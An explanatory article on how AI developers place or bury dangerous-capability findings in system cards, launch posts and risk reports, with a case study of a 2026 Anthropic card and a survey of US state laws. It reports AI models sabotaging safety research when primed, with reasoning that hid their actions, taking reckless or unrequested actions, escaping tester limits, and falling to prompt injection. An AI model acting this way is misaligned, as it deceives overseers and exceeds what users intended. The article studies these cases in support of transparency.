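# Disclosing dangerous-capability findings in AI model documentation and release notes

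## What model documentation contains and how a finding can be buried in it

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies publish documents that state what each model they release is for, how well it performs and how they tested it for safety. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, also publish results from tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a serious cyberattack, or act outside human control. Readers can miss these results because the same document may also report scores in mathematics, coding and many other areas, and because developers often spread information about one model over several documents.

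### The documents and their readers

The developer writes all the main documents about a model and chooses what comes first in each. The oldest kind is the model card, which states a model's intended uses, test results and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), a preprint presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed a card of one or two pages and gave examples for a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues were mainly concerned with models that work well for some groups of people and badly for others, such as commercial face recognition, which had performed badly on darker-skinned women. Their template has nine sections, with ethical considerations and caveats at the end. The entry on uses outside a model's scope was inspired by warning labels on food and toys.

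The format spread after Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, adopted it. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 of the cards. Their content was uneven. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten cards with 26 sets of ethical guidelines and found that developers wrote mostly about capabilities and reliability. Many cards contain little about ethics. The paper suggests this may be because the original template put a vaguely defined ethics section at the end, but it did not test this explanation. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) notes that the template also has no dedicated place for safety tests or risk assessments.

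The system card is the longer form that developers use for frontier models. It covers the model, its safety tests and its safeguards (measures that limit harmful use, such as a filter that blocks certain requests). OpenAI has issued one with each major model since GPT-4 in 2023, according to a short news notice, *GPT-5.5 System Card Released*. Developers use the names loosely, and Google still calls its document a model card.

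Developers publish three other kinds of document besides the card. Release notes are a short public list of what is new or changed, and programmers who build products on a model read them to learn what they must adapt. The launch post is the developer's public announcement. It reaches far more customers and journalists than the card does, and it is partly advertising. Anthropic's post for Claude Fable 5, for example, included praise from early customers. A periodic risk report covers all of a developer's models at a given date. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the risk report sets out the overall level of risk, and the card sets out how one new model changes it.

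Mitchell and colleagues listed seven groups of readers for the two-page model card they proposed, from software developers to people affected by a model's decisions. System cards have nearly all of these readers and others besides. A customer wants to know if the model suits a task, a researcher wants to check the methods, a journalist may have an hour to read the card, and an investor is looking for liabilities. Regulators now have a legal interest, since California's SB 53 requires a transparency report with each new frontier model.

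### How long the documents have become

The commonly quoted length of the Fable 5 card, 319 pages, comes from *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each major card. That is about right, since the edition Anthropic revised on 25 June 2026 ends on page 317. The usual figure for GPT-5.6 is 77 pages, but it predates the current edition. OpenAI first published a card for a limited preview, and the contents list of the current *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, runs to page 79. The 26 pages reported for Gemini 3 Pro are the length of a separate safety report that Google DeepMind published alongside the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, so they exclude material that the other two developers put in a single document.

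The two cards are closer in length on dangerous capabilities than their total page counts suggest. In Anthropic's card, the two chapters on catastrophic risk and cyberattacks run from page 15 to page 68. That is roughly 54 pages, or about a sixth of the card, and ordinary capability benchmarks take up slightly more. OpenAI's equivalent chapter runs from page 32 to the end, roughly 48 pages.

Cards don't always get longer. The contents list of the GPT-5.5 card from April 2026 stops at page 42, so OpenAI's cards grew a good deal in three months. But in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Mowshowitz puts the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 at just over 200 pages, well below its predecessor. Word counts are a better guide than page counts, which depend on typesetting. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards and their supporting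 pages, about 476,000 words in total. They found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words, which would take about two hours to read at 250 words a minute.

### From a test score to a threshold

A dangerous-capability finding is a test result or judgement about whether a model could materially help cause severe harm. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". The constraint varies by actor and might be expertise, money, materials or time.

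Reassuring results count as findings too. Musheno cites two results, and a reader needs both. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, researchers detected no significant effect on whether people completed the physical steps. Findings about harmful behaviour, weakened safeguards or incidents belong to the wider class of safety-relevant findings, because a model can misbehave without being especially capable of harm.

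Developers use capability thresholds to turn findings into decisions. A threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer's own framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework has levels called High and Critical. Google has Critical Capability Levels, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes an earlier warning tier added in April 2026. Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1 and CB-2.

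Anthropic's treatment of Mythos 5 shows the steps. (Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is the public version with extra safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 is the version for vetted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted.)

1. Anthropic defines the threshold. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known types of chemical or biological weapon and use them with potentially catastrophic results.
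2. It picks a test and a mark. One of several tests consists of multiple-choice questions on virology, some with images. Human experts averaged 0.221, and Anthropic treats any score at or above that as notable.
3. It runs the test on an earlier version of the model that it had trained not to refuse. The score was 0.56, about two and a half times the experts' average.
4. It sets the score beside other evidence, which was mixed. On two longer virology tasks with a mark of 0.80, the model scored 0.77 and 0.91. When Anthropic tested whether the model could design DNA that slips past the screening of companies that make DNA to order, it succeeded against at least one screening method for 2 of 10 viruses, short of the mark for even low concern.
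5. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model passes CB-1, and decided to treat it as if it does.

The striking score had little effect on the classification. Anthropic writes that it would have classed the model as CB-1 by default, based on expert testing and the model's general ability, unless there was compelling evidence to the contrary.

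CB-2 was harder to judge. It concerns novel weapons, and whether a model can replace the few specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. In an exercise on defending rice against a hypothetical engineered fungus, two of three teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 beat all three teams that included specialists. Graders estimated that the plans, which took the teams 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic weighed these results against the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement, and noted that it could not check in a laboratory whether the biological designs would work. It concluded that the model is near the border of CB-2 but does not cross it. A reader who learns only that the threshold was "not crossed" misses this evidence, which most people would find more worrying than the virology score behind the CB-1 verdict.

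### Four ways to bury a finding

A buried disclosure is a true statement that a reasonable reader is likely to miss or underestimate because of how the developer placed, divided or worded it. It doesn't have to be intentional. A conscientious team that publishes everything it has can bury a finding as thoroughly as one that wants to hide it.

The most familiar way to bury a finding is to put it deep in the document. On page 18 of the Fable 5 card, Anthropic writes that a determined attempt by a sophisticated, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model's biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the model. Anthropic adds that it does not think such states are currently prioritising this. It left the risk out of its two-page executive summary. Page 18 is not near the end of the document, and anyone looking for biology will reach it,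 but a reader who stops at page 4 will miss it. Repetition across cards makes the problem worse. Mowshowitz, one of the most committed readers of these documents, writes that after several very similar cards he will "gloss over the things that did not much change".

A developer can also split a finding between documents. Google DeepMind puts full test results in its safety reports and summaries in its model cards. OpenAI's card for the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 refers readers to the July card for details of the safeguards. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributes one judgement to increased uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, and refers readers to its August risk report for the discussion. Splitting the material this way reasonably avoids making each document even longer, but readers have to know that the other document exists, and there are many to look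 through. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, for example, lists system cards, addenda to system cards and dated updates as separate entries. Dhar and colleagues describe the same scattering across AI documentation generally, which leaves readers to piece the evidence together.

A reassuring summary can also bury a finding. OpenAI helpfully opens the GPT-5.6 card with the six most important things to know. The first item is three sentences long and begins with cybersecurity, where OpenAI reports a meaningful step up that does not reach the Critical level. It ends with a finding that in coding tasks GPT-5.6 showed a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, including by taking actions nobody had asked for, though the rates remained low. This is a regression (a safety measure on which a new model does worse than its predecessor), but it appears under a headline about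 a different subject. Launch posts can obscure findings too. In the paragraph on alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) in its Fable 5 post, Anthropic calls the level of misbehaviour low and similar to that of an earlier model. In the card's summary, it adds that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that analysis of its internal workings indicates it is aware that these are transgressive.

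Technical wording can obscure a finding even on the first page. In its executive summary, Anthropic says it treats Mythos 5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, which it glosses as "around the synthesis of non-novel weapons". The definition, which refers to an undergraduate science degree and catastrophic damage, appears fourteen pages later. Both statements are accurate, but a newspaper reader or a legislator would learn what Anthropic believes it has built only from the definition. Dhar and colleagues identify excess terminology as a barrier for non-experts. The harm is greatest when a label replaces the fact that would make a reader stop.

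### Burying, omission and the question of prominence

A buried finding is already public, so the developer can truthfully say it disclosed the finding, and any remedy has to address placement and wording. Readers cannot find an omitted finding however carefully they read, so the remedy there is a duty to publish. Campsie and colleagues note that Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model to come with extensive documentation. The problem with earlier Grok models was omission, which a rule about prominence would not have fixed.

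In a long prose document, a missing test leaves no visible gap, so a reader who fails to find a result cannot tell whether it is absent or merely hard to find. A fixed format makes the gap easier to see. When Dhar and colleagues filled in their own standard form for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small openly available model, the safety rows stayed blank.

Developers do sometimes report such findings prominently. Anthropic states on the first page of its summary that the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. But it left the point about theft on page 18. Anthropic chose both placements, and at present such choices rest largely with the company selling the model. An alternative is to require that dangerous-capability findings appear separately and prominently, where a reader with ten minutes would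 see them. Anyone who favours such a requirement has to settle which findings are important enough ("material", in legal terms), where they should go, how to word them, what to withhold because it would help an attacker, and when to update them.

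## Where findings appeared in recent system cards

A reader can check whether a developer has buried a finding by looking for it in each of the developer's documents, from the most widely read to the one few people finish. Anthropic published the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Its executive summary included two of four serious findings in the card. One of the two it left out caused a public row within hours.

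### How to trace a finding

Tracing findings has to start with the most detailed documentation, because readers must already know about a finding to notice that a summary omits it.

1. Find the fullest account in the body of the card. Write it down in one sentence with its number, the comparison and any condition attached.
2. Look for it in four places, in the order in which a reader meets them: the launch post, the executive summary, the summary of the relevant section, and the body.
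3. Record the first place where it appears and the heading above it.
4. Compare the wording from place to place, watching for numbers that drop out and comparisons that change.
5. Note the date of the edition, since developers revise cards after release.

A sentence should not count as an appearance of a finding if it would read the same had the finding not existed. For example, "Misbehaviour was low" does not report that one particular kind of misbehaviour rose. The procedure measures only placement and wording, so it cannot show whether a finding should have been more prominent or whether anyone meant to hide it.

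### Four findings in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

The page numbers in the table come from the 11 June edition. The last row describes the original 9 June text, which Anthropic has since replaced.

| Finding | Launch post | Executive summary | Section summary | Body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less certain judgement on novel chemical and biological weapons | General concern only, no threshold | Yes, as a "much less clear judgment" | Page 18: risk higher than for any previous model | Page 33: "near the border" of the threshold |
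| UK AI Security Institute's result on compromising safety research | No | No | Pages 53 and 100: higher than earlier models, no figures | Page 130: 14%, against 1–2% for earlier models |
| Regressions on suicide and self-harm | No | Yes, as "some regressions", largely dealt with | None | Page 79: 54% appropriate responses, against 70% |
| Safeguard that covertly weakened answers about frontier model development | No | No | None | Section 1.5, about page 13 |

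Strictly speaking, only the weapons judgement is a dangerous-capability finding. The institute's result and the self-harm regressions concern the model's behaviour. The last row concerns a limit that Anthropic had built into its product as a safeguard, and doesn't describe the model's capabilities. It belongs in the table because customers clearly wanted to know about it and had to find it in the same documents.

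Anthropic handled the weapons judgement best of the four, though the wording is more worrying later in the document. On page 18 Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 can probably speed up expert teams developing a novel biological weapon and materially improve their chances of success. It thinks the model may already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. It judges the resulting catastrophic risk to be low, but higher than for any previous model and with significant uncertainty. The executive summary includes the verdict and the uncertainty, but omits that the risk is the highest so far. The launch post includes less. In it, Anthropic expresses concern about well-resourced attackers and describes a test involving the non-pathogenic viruses that researchers use in gene therapy, but does not mention that it has a threshold for novel weapons or how close the model came to it.

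The self-harm finding also appeared in the executive summary, where Anthropic explicitly called it a regression but didn't give its size. In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, Mythos 5 responded appropriately 54% of the time, compared with 70% for Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model that Anthropic released in April. The margins of error are around 14 points either way, so the scores alone don't establish whether Mythos 5 is worse. But Anthropic's policy experts read the conversations and judged the new model slightly weaker overall.

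Anthropic adds in the summary that it largely dealt with the problem by changing the claude.ai system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model in its own chat app. Fable 5 scored 96% with that prompt and 58% without it. Companies that build their own products on the model don't get the prompt automatically. Anthropic encourages them to add similar protections, but it does so on page 80. It also concedes there that the new instructions did less to reduce one fault, validating self-harm as an effective way of coping.

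The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had Mythos 5 act as a research assistant working on AI safety inside an AI company. In the basic version of the test, the model did not sabotage the research, and it partly refused to help less often than earlier models did. AISI then ran a version in which it wrote the start of the transcript itself, so that the model appeared to have already begun sabotaging the work. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. When the invented transcript included reasoning and Mythos 5 continued the sabotage, its own reasoning did not match its actions in 69% of cases, which AISI treats as a sign of covert behaviour. Mythos Preview behaved similarly, but Opus 4.8 never showed this mismatch.

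AISI called the increase noteworthy. It also stressed that a model may never meet such a situation in real use, and that all the models could tell its tests from real work when asked to. Anthropic first reports the result on page 53, where it credits unnamed external testers and says it does not consider the behaviour actively dangerous. It links the result to AISI on page 100 and gives the 14% figure thirty pages later.

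Anthropic's executive summary does include findings from two other outside testers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reached a conclusion consistent with Anthropic's own on automated research. Gray Swan, a security company, recorded the best score yet on one of its benchmarks. Both results were favourable, which looks bad when the summary omits AISI's result. But the summary also includes the weapons judgement and the self-harm regressions, so the omission doesn't prove that Anthropic has a policy of hiding bad news. A more ordinary explanation is that AISI's result takes a paragraph to explain and Anthropic did not think it dangerous.

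Wording can also make a finding in the summary seem less serious. Anthropic writes there that Mythos 5 does "sometimes still" act recklessly or destructively, which suggests that nothing has changed. But on page 99 Anthropic says the rate is somewhat higher than for Opus 4.8, and on page 132 it calls this an apparent regression. The behaviour was rare, though, occurring in 1–2% of sessions in a test designed to provoke it. A summary can also make a risk sound greater than the body does. Until a correction on 25 June, Anthropic described the alignment risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body.

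Before publication, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment chapter and access to many of the company's internal discussions, and asked whether the draft misrepresented anything material or left out an important concern. The model replied that the draft included every substantive concern it had found, with figures, and reported AISI's findings in full. Anthropic thought the reply was broadly reasonable, if slightly too warm. The reply was fair about AISI's findings, but Anthropic's question did not specifically cover where findings appeared in the document, and a check for completeness does not detect findings that are included but hard to find.

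### The safeguard that users could not see

When one of Fable 5's biology or cybersecurity safeguards triggers in Anthropic's apps, an older model answers instead and the user gets a notice. In the launch post, Anthropic promised to discuss each of the new safeguards in turn. It described the ones for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model), but not a fourth that it had also built.

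The fourth appeared only in the card, in a section of the introduction on new safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it had added measures to make Claude less effective on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. It worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky models without comparable safeguards. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the controversial statement that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, without switching to another model, but its answers would be worse because Anthropic would modify the request or adjust the model. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

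Readers found the passage within hours. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, credited a post by Jonathon Ready with highlighting it. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included both AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic and open-source researchers who already disliked its closed approach. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the measure "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everybody else.

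Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, made a narrower objection in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He found the visible filters frustrating but accepted that Anthropic had the right to use them. He objected to a model that became less intelligent without notifying him, which he called misaligned by definition. He asked why Anthropic had not used a visible filter for AI research too.

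On 10 June, the day after the launch, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the company would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," the spokesperson said, and apologised. The company warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the new filter. On 11 June it rewrote the passage in the card. A request that triggers the filter in Anthropic's apps now goes to an Opus model, and the user gets a notice. Programmers who use the model directly get a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to take over. The restriction itself remains. In a note added to Interconnects the same day, Lambert praised the quick change but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust.

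The hidden safeguard's estimated reach, 0.03% of requests, helps explain how Anthropic could have misjudged this. Anthropic expected the visible safeguards to trigger in just under 5% of sessions, and it explained them at length in the launch post. Requests and sessions are different units, but the visible safeguards clearly have a much larger effect. If a developer decides what to feature by counting the customers affected, leaving out the hidden safeguard makes sense.

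But critics objected mainly to the doubt the safeguard creates, not to how often it triggers. Once people know that a model's answers may be deliberately weakened without notice, anyone who gets a poor answer about machine learning has to wonder whether the model failed or its developer weakened it, even if their request never triggered the safeguard.

Depth was not the real problem either. Goldman describes the paragraph as buried in a 319-page card, which suggests somewhere around page 250. It was near the front, a couple of pages after the table of contents. Anthropic buried it by leaving it out of both the launch post and the executive summary, and by telling readers of the post that it was going through each new safeguard. (Page 250 does come into the story. In the revised card, that is where Anthropic keeps its discussion of the hidden version, in a chapter on whether the model has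 a welfare of its own.)

### Simula's analysis of the card

The most systematic outside criticism came from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, which summarised its work in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The researchers compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, assessing how transparent the documents were and whether outsiders could verify their claims. They did not test any models.

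They concluded that outsiders cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because these depend on internal testing tools, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. They found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. They credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either company about comparisons with competitors' models and about contamination, which means that a model has seen test material during training. But they faulted Anthropic for no longer disclosing certain details about contamination and for the covert safeguard, although the summary does not mention that Anthropic reversed it.

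Anthropic ran two of its biology tests on unpublished data from a biotechnology company, Dyno Therapeutics, so that Mythos 5 could not have seen the answers in training. Keeping the data secret also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests.

Simula's harshest criticism is that Anthropic reported safety regressions under a reassuring headline, without drawing attention to them. The system card supports Simula's three examples to different degrees.

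Simula claims that Mythos 5 is about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. The figure compares AISI's 14% for Mythos 5 with 2% for Mythos Preview. Compared with Opus 4.8, it would be fourteen times. Simula doesn't mention that AISI had already written the start of the sabotage, which readers need to know to interpret the figure. Without that opening, Mythos 5 did not compromise the research at all. Simula also describes the behaviour as the model working against attempts to test it, but AISI was testing whether it would sabotage research it had been asked to help with. Anthropic gave the result too little prominence, but Simula made it sound worse than it was when drawing attention to it.

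Simula's claim that Fable 5 handled self-harm less well is correct for long conversations without Anthropic's system prompt. In the chat app, however, Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8, which scored 85%. The accusation that Anthropic reported findings quietly is weakest here, because Anthropic included the regression in its executive summary.

The remaining example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them. Simula writes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards are less effective at blocking these attacks. Anthropic reports several tests with conflicting results. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better. For the Gray Swan benchmark, it shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 100 attempts.

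| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 100 attempts | 4.8% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Coding, no added safeguards | 0.45% | 0.0% | 7.03% |
| Computer use, no added safeguards | 0.82% | 0.43% | 7.14% |
| Web browsing, safeguards in use at release | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Web browsing, updated safeguards | 0% | 0% | 0.08% |

Mythos 5 generally did worse than Mythos Preview, but Anthropic never offered Mythos Preview to the general public. Opus 4.8 is the fairer comparison for most customers, and Mythos 5 was far more resistant than Opus 4.8 in coding and computer use. Mythos 5 also had the best result Anthropic had seen on the Gray Swan benchmark. Simula's summary omits these comparisons and the Gray Swan result.

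Simula could have made a stronger case from the web-browsing test. With the safeguards Anthropic was using at the time, 13 times as many attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 as against Opus 4.8. Anthropic responded by developing updated safeguards that stopped every attack in the test, but it was still only planning to deploy them when it published the card. The executive summary leaves out browsing but mentions coding, computer use and the record on the Gray Swan benchmark, which by Anthropic's own account has become less informative. In the body of the card, Anthropic writes that its models have been at or near the best possible score on that benchmark for several releases, and that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

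### Tracing findings at OpenAI and Google

The procedure needs some adjustment for other developers because they divide the material differently. Simula reports comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and treats them as an industry-wide pattern, but its summary gives no figures and names no specific regression at Google.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card shows why it helps to record a finding's heading as well as its page. The regression in coding tasks is in the card's opening list, so no finding could rank higher by page number, but OpenAI put it in an item that starts with cybersecurity.

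OpenAI has a separate safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. It gives readers who care mainly about safety an obvious place to start, and it presents the safety findings apart from mathematics and coding scores that could draw attention away from them. It also adds a document between the launch post and the full card for anyone tracing a finding. The overview helps if it includes adverse results with their numbers and comparisons. If it gives only the verdicts, readers could come away reassured and never open the card.

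For tracing where a finding appears, Google's model card is equivalent to an executive summary and its safety report to the body. Most people who read the card will never see a result that Google gives in the report but omits from the card, so such a result is in much the same position as AISI's 14%.

### When other people find what is buried

Anthropic published the card for Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The card, about 244 pages long, described an alarming incident in which the model got past limits its testers had set. The incident made headlines. Two months later, on the day Fable 5 came out, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reminded readers that Anthropic had at first thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model like this.

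Together with the covert safeguard, this is good evidence that a finding can reach the public even when it appears deep in a very long document. Journalists, bloggers and researchers read the cards so that other people don't have to, and they can get quick results, as when they forced Anthropic to reverse a policy in about a day. Anyone arguing for a rule on prominence has to address this evidence.

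These readers pass on what interests or affects them, though. An alarming incident makes a good story. The covert safeguard affected AI researchers, who are among the few people who read system cards on the day they appear and who have large audiences. The self-harm regressions mattered most to people in distress using apps built by other companies. Those people are unlikely to read a system card, and a developer who could have protected them might have read only the executive summary, where Anthropic wrote that it had largely dealt with the problem.

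## What AI laws require developers to publish

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union (EU) have all made rules on what the developers of the most capable models must publish or report to officials. The three state laws all use the phrase "clearly and conspicuously publish". This probably means only that a report must be easy to find on the developer's website, which would let the developer put a finding anywhere inside the report. The EU asks for far more detail, most of which goes to a regulator.

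### Who must publish what under SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

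Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The basic report has seven items, none of which is a test result: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A developer with $400 million in revenue could find that its model was highly capable of designing pathogens, omit that finding, and still have a complete report.

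Only large frontier developers have to report on danger. They must add summaries of:

- their assessments of catastrophic risk under their own safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved
- other steps they took to follow the framework.

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A finding that a model is very good at helping human hackers may therefore fall outside the definition, because the cyberattack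 category covers only attacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

Three of the four findings traced through the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card fit this definition badly or not at all. Anthropic's judgement on novel biological weapons clearly belongs in the required summaries. The regressions on suicide and self-harm don't, however many people they affect, because those harms don't arise from a single incident of a listed kind. The UK AI Security Institute's sabotage result arguably bears on loss of control, but Anthropic would have to summarise it only if it formed part of an assessment under Anthropic's own framework. Otherwise the law requires a developer to state how far outside evaluators were involved, not what they found. The hidden safeguard against frontier AI development might count as a general restriction on use, which is one of the seven basic items, and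 Anthropic did include it in the card.

Developers have considerable control over the scope of these duties. A large developer's framework must describe how it sets and assesses its capability thresholds and how it decides that a modified model is different enough to need a new report. A developer that assesses more under its framework has to summarise more. Findings about models that a company uses only internally go to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the public can't obtain them through a records request.

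### "Clearly and conspicuously"

Under SB 53, a developer must "clearly and conspicuously publish on its internet website a transparency report". The adverbs modify "publish", and the list of required contents that follows includes no rule about their order, length or prominence. The natural reading is therefore that a developer must post the report where people will find it. A developer would have trouble defending a report that no page on its site linked to, or one that customers could read only after logging in.

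The rest of the statute supports this reading. The California Legislature used the same phrase for a developer's safety framework and for any revised version of it, and both are whole documents. It defined twelve terms, including "property", but not this phrase. It required reports of critical safety incidents to include "a short and plain statement" of what happened, but wrote no such rule about wording for the results of risk assessments.

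Under the clause on system cards, a developer that publishes the required information "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card" counts as compliant. The legislature did not limit the document's size or ask for a separate section. It encouraged developers to match or exceed industry best practice, but expressly did not require them to.

Suppose a large developer links a 300-page card from its launch post, and there is a worrying result on page 200. Its legal position depends on what else it has written:

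- If its only summary of the result is on page 200, it has complied. The law requires a summary, and the system-card clause lets the developer put it there.
- If the card opens with an executive summary that leaves the result out, the Attorney General could argue that the developer has not really summarised "the results" of its assessments. The developer would reply that nobody required an executive summary and that the card as a whole contains the information. The developer has the better argument.
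- If it states near the front that the model poses little catastrophic risk, and page 200 gives good reason to doubt this, it has a more serious problem, because SB 53 bans misleading statements.

That ban covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. It applies to all frontier developers and isn't limited to the transparency report, so it should also cover launch posts. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. A developer with a defensible overall judgement could probably rely on this exemption even if its summary was more positive than the evidence later in the document.

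The ban may therefore not help when a developer buries a finding. Anthropic did not mention in its launch post for Fable 5 that it judged the risk from novel biological weapons to be higher than for any previous model. The ban applies to statements, and Anthropic omitted this comparison rather than denying it. To use the ban, the Attorney General would have to show that the omission made something the developer did write misleading.

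A lawyer could reasonably argue for a broader reading of "clearly and conspicuously", under which a developer hasn't clearly published information that hardly anyone will find. The act directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and the legislature said it acted partly to alert the public to serious risks. But the broader reading would leave the system-card clause with very little effect. The legislature allowed developers to use documents that were already long, and a court would be reluctant to add a layout rule that the legislature could easily have written.

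Splitting a finding between documents may be riskier for a developer than burying it deep in one. The clause refers to "a larger document", in the singular, and the basic duty is to publish a report that contains everything on the list. A card that refers readers to an earlier card or a separate risk report for a required result does not contain that result. A court might well accept a set of linked documents as one report, but the text gives a developer less protection in that case than when the result is on page 200 of a single document.

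The possible penalties are small. A large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in that category. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the act sets no civil penalty for smaller frontier developers that fail to publish.

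### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was a different law before it was amended. According to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's publication duties almost word for word, including the seven basic items, the four summaries for large developers, the phrase "clearly and conspicuously", and the system-card clause. A developer that can disclose a finding on page 200 of a document under California's law can therefore do the same under New York's.

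The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and again applies only to large developers. The act also requires large developers to file a "disclosure statement" every two years. The statement identifies the developer, its addresses, its main owners and its contacts, but does not have to cover what its models can do.

New York's act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that could change where developers report their findings. The act lets the office make rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. Its examples include information about incidents and sharing plans, but none concerns layout. The system-card clause also limits the office, which can't easily declare a report inadequate when the statute treats it as compliant. The office might have more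 success requiring an extra document, such as a two-page statement of the most serious findings, than telling developers how to arrange the card.

Illinois was the third state to enact such a law. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as using the same core template. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has wording on transparency reports similar to the earlier laws', and its penalties match New York's.

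Illinois's law doesn't require large developers to publish a safety framework until January 2028, but its subsection on transparency reports has no delayed start. Throughout 2027, a large developer that releases a new model will therefore have to publish summaries of assessments conducted under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require. This should cause little difficulty for companies that already have a framework for California.

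Illinois has the only real formatting rule in the three laws. Large developers must provide their summaries in a machine-readable format, so that people can verify claims about models more easily. The system-card clause doesn't clearly excuse them from this. Under that clause, a card satisfies the paragraphs that require the seven basic items and the summaries, but the format rule is in a separate paragraph. The act doesn't define "machine-readable", and a developer might argue that an ordinary PDF qualifies. If the term means structured data, researchers could extract the summaries from every card and compare them without reading 300 pages. That could help readers find a result on page 200 more than the word "conspicuously" does, provided the developer included the result in its summary.

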